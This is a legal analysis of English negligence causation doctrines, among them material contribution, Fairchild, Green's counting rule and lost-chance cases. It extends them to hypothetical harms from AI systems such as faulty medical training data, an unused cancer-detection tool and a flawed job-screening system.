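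McGhee worked in hot, dusty brick kilns and developed dermatitis. His employers were not at fault for the dust he met at work, but they carelessly provided no showers, so he cycled home with it still on his skin. Barker was exposed to asbestos by two careless employers and during a period of self-employment. In *Sienkiewicz*, the UK Supreme Court explained that the defendant was the only known source of asbestos at work and that the exposure was very small. The innocent source was asbestos in the general atmosphere. In *McGhee* and *Sienkiewicz*, the number of careless sources equals the number of innocent ones, so the claimant has not shown that a breach was more likely than not to be responsible.

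Chan tests the rule with a man called Arnold, who has mesothelioma after breathing asbestos from three tortious sources and two innocent ones. Arnold wins under Green's rule. Chan objects that mesothelioma may result from an accumulation of dust or from a single speck, and that there is no reason to assume the five sources contributed equally. If a single speck caused the disease, and each tortious source supplied 10% of the dust while each innocent source supplied 35%, the chance that the speck came from a tortious source would be about 30%, even though three of the five sources were tortious.

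Green answers that counting is the next best method when nobody can compare the contributions. That is fair if the court knows nothing about the amounts, but it often knows something. The count also depends on how a lawyer divides up the sources. If the factory in *Sienkiewicz* had changed hands halfway through the claimant's time there, and both owners had been careless, there would have been two tortious sources and one innocent one, so she would win despite having breathed exactly the same dust.

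Chan would limit Green's test to cases in which every source was tortious. This avoids the arithmetic, since some breach must then have caused the harm, but it would exclude Barker because he was also exposed while self-employed.

A court could instead use statistics about the size of each risk. On this argument, a breach that more than doubled the risk was probably the cause. The calculation for reruns of the dosing system applies the same test, because a safeguard prevents more than half of the lethal orders only if leaving it out more than doubles their number. Judges are wary of the method. Pinsent Masons' *Sienkiewicz v Greif* reports that the Supreme Court would not base liability for mesothelioma on such data while science cannot show how the cancer starts. In *Williams*, Toulson accepted that statistics can be very helpful but warned against applying them mechanically.

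The choice of doctrine also affects how much a claimant receives. In *Barker*, the House of Lords decided that a defendant liable only for increasing a risk should pay in proportion to the risk it created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma in 2006 but left it in place for other diseases. *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors* (2016) concerned lung cancer. The claim was worth £175,000 if the employers had materially contributed to the cancer, but £61,600 if they had only increased the risk of it. The Court of Appeal chose the smaller sum. Someone injured by an AI system would probably face the same reduction if a judge extended *Fairchild* to the case.

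### Two waste plants, and a third

The UKJT thinks that judges could apply both doctrines to AI. It discussed *Fairchild* in its draft and added material contribution to the final Legal Statement. Mishcon de Reya quotes its view that there is "no reason in principle" against applying material contribution to AI. The UKJT is slightly more tentative about *Fairchild*. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, it notes that courts have not used *Fairchild* outside personal injury.

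According to Mandagere, the UKJT's version of material contribution applies only if there were several wrongdoers and the damage would not have occurred but for their collective action. This test is very close to Green's stage one, and it is narrower than the case law on material contribution. Wardlaw and Williams would both fail it, because each sued over a single organisation's breach that had combined with a cause that was nobody's fault.

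Mills & Reeve and Mishcon de Reya both say that the Supreme Court recently endorsed material contribution as a more general principle, but neither firm names the judgment. It may be *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), a case about insurance for losses in the Covid pandemic. In that case, the Court imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No individual's push was necessary or sufficient, but it seemed right to call each one a cause.

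*What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the UKJT's example of two waste plants on a river, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Both plants negligently discharge the same amount of waste, and together they push the pollution above a threshold.

Suppose that the threshold is 10 units and each plant discharges 6. The total is 12, but it would have been 6 if either plant had discharged nothing. Each discharge was therefore a but-for cause, and the claimant doesn't need a special doctrine. The same is true for any other amounts that together reach the threshold, as long as the river was otherwise clean and neither plant could have reached the threshold alone.

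This changes if a third plant carelessly discharges another 6 units. The total is now 18, and removing any one plant leaves 12, which is still too much, so no plant is a but-for cause. If none of the three breaches had occurred, the river would be clean, so the breaches together caused the damage. Stapleton's example of the poisoned fish has the same structure, and the UKJT needs its doctrine for this situation.

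The river case is harder to place among Green's categories. It does not meet her conditions for material contribution, because no single discharge was necessary. It is not a case of material increase in risk either, because what each plant did is known. It resembles overdetermination in that one plant's waste could have replaced another's, but no plant's discharge was enough on its own to pollute the river, whereas each hunter's shot was enough to kill the walker.

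Her two stages still resolve the case. The river would have stayed below the threshold if nobody had been careless. Assuming that the three discharges arrived together, all of them were in the water when it passed 10 units, so all three operators are liable. If the third discharge arrived after the fish had died, its operator is not liable for the fish. The result is the same whichever plant used AI, provided that a person or company was careless in running that plant.

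So Green and the UKJT would probably agree on the outcome in the river example but disagree about whether material contribution is an exception to the but-for test. The UKJT has to treat it as one because the ordinary but-for test fails here. Green can deny that it is one because the example satisfies stage one of her analysis without it.

### Faulty training data from several suppliers

The harder AI cases are those in which nobody knows what each contributor did. Applying Green's counting rule to them is another extrapolation.

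Suppose a developer trains a model to recommend drug doses, using patient records from five suppliers. Three suppliers carelessly provide records with the wrong doses. The other two also provide wrong doses, but no reasonable check would have found their mistakes. The model recommends far too much of a drug, and a patient's kidneys fail. Assume the suppliers owed the patient a duty of care.

If Green's counting rule applied, the patient would succeed at stage one, because three of the sources are tortious and two are innocent, as in Arnold's case. But the rule is only for causes that nobody can discover. Nobody can rerun an asbestos worker's life without one of his employers, whereas an expert can correct the three careless suppliers' records, retrain the model and see whether it still recommends the overdose. Because training involves some randomness, the expert would have to repeat the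 comparison, as with the reruns of the dosing system.

Stage one needs only that comparison, while the ordinary but-for test would need a separate set of models for each supplier. Under the ordinary test, all three suppliers might also escape liability, if correcting one supplier's records alone never made a difference. To apply stage two, the expert would still have to find out whether each supplier's errors were affecting the model when it chose the dose. But the errors may well have worked cumulatively, like the dust Wardlaw inhaled, in which case the claim would be more like *Bonnington* than *Fairchild*.

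This experiment could be affordable for a small model, but for a very large one it could cost far more than the patient's claim is worth. The cause is then expensive to discover but not unknowable in the way Green requires, so the patient cannot use the counting rule and may be unable to pay for the ordinary kind of proof.

If the developer has deleted the original records, the experiment may be impossible, but because of missing records rather than a limit of science. Mandagere explains that courts can judge a claimant's evidence benevolently, and the defendant's critically, when the defendant's own breach made proof difficult. This would help the patient against a developer who should have kept the records, but not obviously against the suppliers, who did not delete anything.

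A judge who treated very expensive proof as impossible, and so counted the suppliers after all, would ignore information that asbestos cases usually lack. Even without the records themselves, invoices may show that one supplier provided a thousand records and another ten million. Under the counting rule, each supplier would still count as one source.

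## Lost chances, from missed diagnoses to automated refusals

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a patient gets nothing if her doctor's careless mistake reduced her chance of recovery from 40% to zero. Her lawyers may therefore argue that she lost the chance itself and should receive 40% of what the recovery was worth. English courts accept this argument for some financial losses but have not accepted it for physical injury. The argument also fails Green's test in the two leading medical cases, though she treats a third case differently.

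### A boy's hip and a missed cancer

In *Hotson v East Berkshire Health Authority* (1987), a 13-year-old boy fell twelve feet from a tree and fractured his hip. The hospital carelessly missed the fracture for five days. The joint lost its blood supply, which left him permanently disabled. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the fall had torn so many blood vessels that the joint could not be saved, and a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have saved it. According to Casemine's *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, the judge awarded £11,500, a quarter of the full value of the injury, and £150 for five days of pain.

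The House of Lords overturned the £11,500 award. The state of the boy's blood vessels when he reached the hospital was a past fact, and courts decide past facts on the balance of probabilities. Since the joint was probably already beyond saving, the court treated that as certain and held that the hospital had not deprived him of any chance.

The House of Lords faced harder facts in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). In 1994, Malcolm Gregg showed Dr Scott a lump under his arm. Scott told him it was fatty tissue and carelessly failed to refer him to a hospital. It was a lymphoma, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months, during which the cancer spread to his chest. According to the expert evidence, only 42 of 100 such patients would survive ten years free of disease even with prompt treatment. By the trial, Gregg's chance was about 25%. He lost by three votes to two, because he probably would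 not have been cured anyway.

Lord Nicholls, dissenting, called the law crude because a patient whose prospects fall from 60% to 40% can recover damages, but one whose prospects fall from 40% to nothing cannot. He also thought the case differed from *Hotson*, where the number of surviving blood vessels determined what treatment would have achieved, because nobody could identify a comparable fact about Gregg's tumour. Lord Hoffmann replied that Gregg's outcome had a definite cause too, even if doctors did not know it, and that courts deal with such ignorance through the burden of proof.

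### Green's two kinds of chance

Chan explains that Green separates two kinds of lost-chance case. In the first, an opportunity exists independently of the breach, and the breach keeps the claimant from using it. If a friend carelessly loses your raffle ticket, the draw still takes place, but you can no longer win. In the second, the chance cannot be separated from the injury itself, and the parties dispute whether the claimant ever had one. If the boy's blood vessels were already torn, prompt treatment would have given him no chance of recovery.

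Green puts *Hotson* and *Gregg* in the second group. Both claims fail the first stage of her test, because the boy would probably have lost the joint even without the hospital's delay, and Gregg would probably not have been cured even without Scott's mistake. But her test does allow a claim for part of a larger harm, so the boy could keep his £150. Gregg might have recovered damages for the pain the spreading tumour caused but, as Lord Hope pointed out, he had never claimed them.

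Lord Nicholls's distinction means that *Gregg* fits this group less well than *Hotson*. Still, Green's argument does not depend on Lord Hoffmann's view that everything has a definite cause. Her first stage requires that the breach probably made a difference to the damage, and a 42% chance falls short of that, whether the figure reflects medical ignorance or real randomness in the disease. The nature of the chance matters only if a court treats the chance itself as the damage.

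### The operation on a different day

In *Chester v. Afshar* (2004), a House of Lords case, a surgeon advised Miss Chester to have an operation for back pain but failed to warn her of a 1% to 2% risk of serious nerve damage, which was present however well he operated. She had the operation three days after the consultation and suffered that damage. The trial judge found that she would not have had the operation that day if she had been warned, but did not find that she would probably have refused it altogether.

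The claimant won by a majority. Lord Steyn relied on her right to decide what happened to her body, and accepted that the case did not fit neatly within conventional causation principles. Khoury's (2005) paper *Chester v. Afshar* describes the decision as going further than the court had previously dared, because it relaxed the causation rules in a claim against a doctor.

The probabilities can be used to argue for or against causation. The surgeon's silence did not reduce Miss Chester's chance of a good outcome, which was 98% or 99% whenever she had the operation. But because the risk was so small, a later operation would almost certainly have gone well. Lord Steyn stressed this, and it seems to satisfy the literal words of Green's first stage, since the damage would not have occurred "when it did". Lord Bingham, dissenting, thought the timing irrelevant. He gave the example of a traveller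 who postpones his voyage because a company carelessly misplaces his luggage, and who then sails on the Titanic. The company's mistake is a but-for cause of what happens to him, but making the company pay for it would be absurd.

Green puts *Chester* in her first group, because the chance of avoiding the injury existed independently of the surgeon's breach. Chan takes this to mean that the claim passes Green's test, and objects that this compensates Miss Chester for losing her autonomy rather than for her injury. If so, damages for the whole injury are an odd remedy, since she might have chosen the same operation and run the same risk. Chan would treat *Chester* as an anomaly based on policy. Singapore's High Court refused to follow it in *Tong v Yau* (2013).

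The sentence Chan quotes from page 169 of Green's book does not quite support his reading. Green writes that the breach "could have had such an effect", and would have done if, for instance, Miss Chester had shown that she would never have had the operation. She did not show that. A patient who did would win under the ordinary but-for test, as Lord Bingham accepted. On its own, the sentence suggests that Miss Chester brought the right kind of claim but lacked a finding she needed. Chan has a good objection to the actual decision, but this sentence does not commit Green to defending that decision.

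### A detection tool that nobody used

Both AI cases below are extrapolations from Green's distinction, and all their figures are invented. The first builds on an example from the UKJT's Legal Statement. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes the example as a radiologist failing to use an AI system that is extremely good at identifying cancerous tumours and available at a reasonable cost.

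The patient would first have to prove a breach. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), this will probably depend on whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support working without the tool, and whether that opinion withstands logical analysis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that better average results do not create a duty to use a tool unless doctors also have institutional approval and enough information to judge when to rely on it.

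Assume that the radiologist was in breach. There was an 80% chance that the tool would have found the tumour, and a 60% chance of a cure if it had. By the time anyone else found the tumour, it was incurable. The chance that using the tool would have led to a cure is

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The patient loses if the court uses the combined probability of 48%. But if the court decides each step separately, it will conclude that the tool would probably have found the tumour and that treatment would probably have cured it, so she wins full damages.

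No English decision seems to choose expressly between these methods. In *Mallett v McMonagle* (1970), Lord Diplock said that a court deciding what happened in the past treats anything more probable than not as certain. If a court applied that rule to each link in the chain, the patient would win.

*Gregg* supports the opposite conclusion. In the expert's model, 55 of every 100 patients went into complete remission after their first treatment, and about three quarters of those 55 survived for ten years. Gregg would therefore probably have gone into remission with prompt treatment, and a patient in remission would probably survive for ten years. But the chance of both was only about 41%, and a few patients who recovered later bring the total survival rate to 42%. The trial judge accepted that remission was probable but found that a cure was not, and the majority of the House of Lords upheld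 his decision. Lord Phillips suspected that the Court of Appeal had been reacting against treating a 55% chance of remission as a certainty.

None of the judges set a general rule, but multiplying the probabilities is the better method. If each of five steps has a 60% chance given the one before, the whole chain has less than an 8% chance of being completed, yet a claimant who proved each step separately would recover in full. Multiplication also suits Green's first stage, where the court asks one question about the damage.

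Green's distinction has a weakness, because almost any missed diagnosis can be described as a failure to give the patient access to something. The patient's lawyers might try to put her in Green's first group instead, arguing that the tool existed independently of the breach and that the radiologist kept her from it. The same argument could be made about the X-ray machine in *Hotson*. But the relevant chance is the chance of a cure, and whether she had one depended on her tumour.

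### What an error rate proves about one patient

The 80% figure describes how often the tool found tumours in other people. Suppose it finds 90% of large tumours and 50% of small ones, and three quarters of tumours are large, which gives the same overall rate of 80%. If the chance of a cure is 60% for both sizes once the tumour is found, a patient with a large tumour has a 54% chance of a cure and wins, while one with a small tumour has a 30% chance and loses.

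Courts use group statistics when they have nothing better. In *Gregg*, Lord Nicholls accepted that statistics do not show whether a particular patient would have followed the trend, but thought it wrong to reject them for that reason. Berz is more sceptical about using them to prove causation. She compares AI error rates with the evidence in *XYZ v Schering* (2002), where the court had to decide whether a statistical link between contraceptive pills and cardiovascular injury was enough.

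Lord Phillips also thought that the parties in *Gregg* had mistakenly compared two different kinds of figures. They had agreed that the delay reduced Gregg's chances from 42% to 25%. The 42% came from a model of patients of all ages, possibly at different stages of the disease, while the 25% was Gregg's own prognosis after years of treatment and relapse. When asked about the effect of the delay itself, the expert had estimated a fall from about 30% to about 10%. By the time of the appeal, Gregg had survived for about nine years after starting treatment. Lord Phillips suspected that the delay had probably not affected his survival, but had probably caused his relapse and much of his extra treatment.

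The radiologist's patient may have much better evidence than Gregg had, because the hospital probably still has her scan and an expert can run the tool on it. In *Hotson*, nobody could go back and inspect the blood vessels. If the tool finds the tumour, the first step is close to certain, the overall chance of a cure rises to about 60%, and she wins. If the tool misses it, her claim fails, however good the tool's record is with other patients.

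As with any rerun of an AI system, the expert needs the right version of the tool and the settings the radiologist would have used. According to Berz, a court could draw adverse inferences against a hospital that deleted the scan. But a hospital that never bought the tool had no copy to preserve.

### An applicant rejected by software

In the second case, an employer pays a firm to screen job applications with an AI system. Because the firm was careless, the system misreads foreign degrees and rejects a qualified applicant before the employer's panel sees her name. The panel interviews ten people and appoints one.

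This fits Green's first group well. The job and the panel existed whatever the screening firm did, and the firm's mistake kept the applicant from competing. Similarly, in *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman in a beauty competition was not properly told about her interview, and the court awarded her damages for the lost chance of a prize without deciding whether she would have won. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a solicitor's negligence deprived a client of the chance to negotiate a better bargain, and the Court of Appeal again valued the chance.

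Lord Hoffmann explained in *Gregg* that in such claims the claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities what she and the defendant would each have done. If the outcome then depends on a third party, she can recover for the chance that the third party would have acted in her favour. So the applicant would have to show that a properly working system would probably have let her through and that she would probably have gone to the interview. If all ten candidates were equally strong and the job was worth £60,000 more to her than her alternatives, she would recover £6,000.

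The firm might point out that its system wrongly rejects only 5% of qualified applicants, but that figure is very weak evidence of whether her own rejection was wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the system rejects ten of them along with 720 of the unqualified. Only ten of its 730 rejections, or about 1.4%, are then wrong. Her degree certificate and a log showing that the system misread it would still prove that hers was one of the ten.

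Lord Hoffmann suggested that she could recover for a lost chance when Gregg could not may be partly because the law treats people as free to choose, though he thought the distinction ultimately rested on policy. Stevens (2005), in *Gregg v Scott*, a note written on the day of the judgment, objected that a person's state of mind is a fact like any other. He preferred Baroness Hale's point that losing an economic chance is itself an economic loss, while losing a chance to avoid physical injury is not itself a physical injury.

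The choice between these explanations would matter if the employer replaced its panel with a second AI system. An expert might then be able to enter the applicant's details and see whether she would have come first. If human freedom is the reason for valuing chances, that reason no longer applies, and she should recover everything or nothing, as in *Hotson*. On Baroness Hale's approach, she has still lost something of economic value, although a court that knew she would have come last would presumably value it at nothing.

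The applicant's larger problem is showing that the firm owed her a duty of care. Chaplin sued in contract, and the claimant in *Allied Maples* sued its own solicitors. The applicant has no contract with the screening firm and may never have heard of it. Her loss is purely financial, and English courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to avoid causing such losses unless the defendant has taken on some responsibility towards the claimant.

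The applicant's best precedent is *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1995), in which an employer carelessly gave an inaccurate reference. The employee had to prove only that he had lost a reasonable chance of a new job. A screening report resembles a reference because both assess a named person and can put an employer off hiring them. But Spring had worked for the business that gave the reference, while the screening firm was working only for the prospective employer. A court could extend *Spring* to cover the applicant, but she could not count on it. Her claim would be more secure if she had hired a recruitment agency herself and it had used the faulty system, because she could then sue for breach of contract, as Chaplin did.
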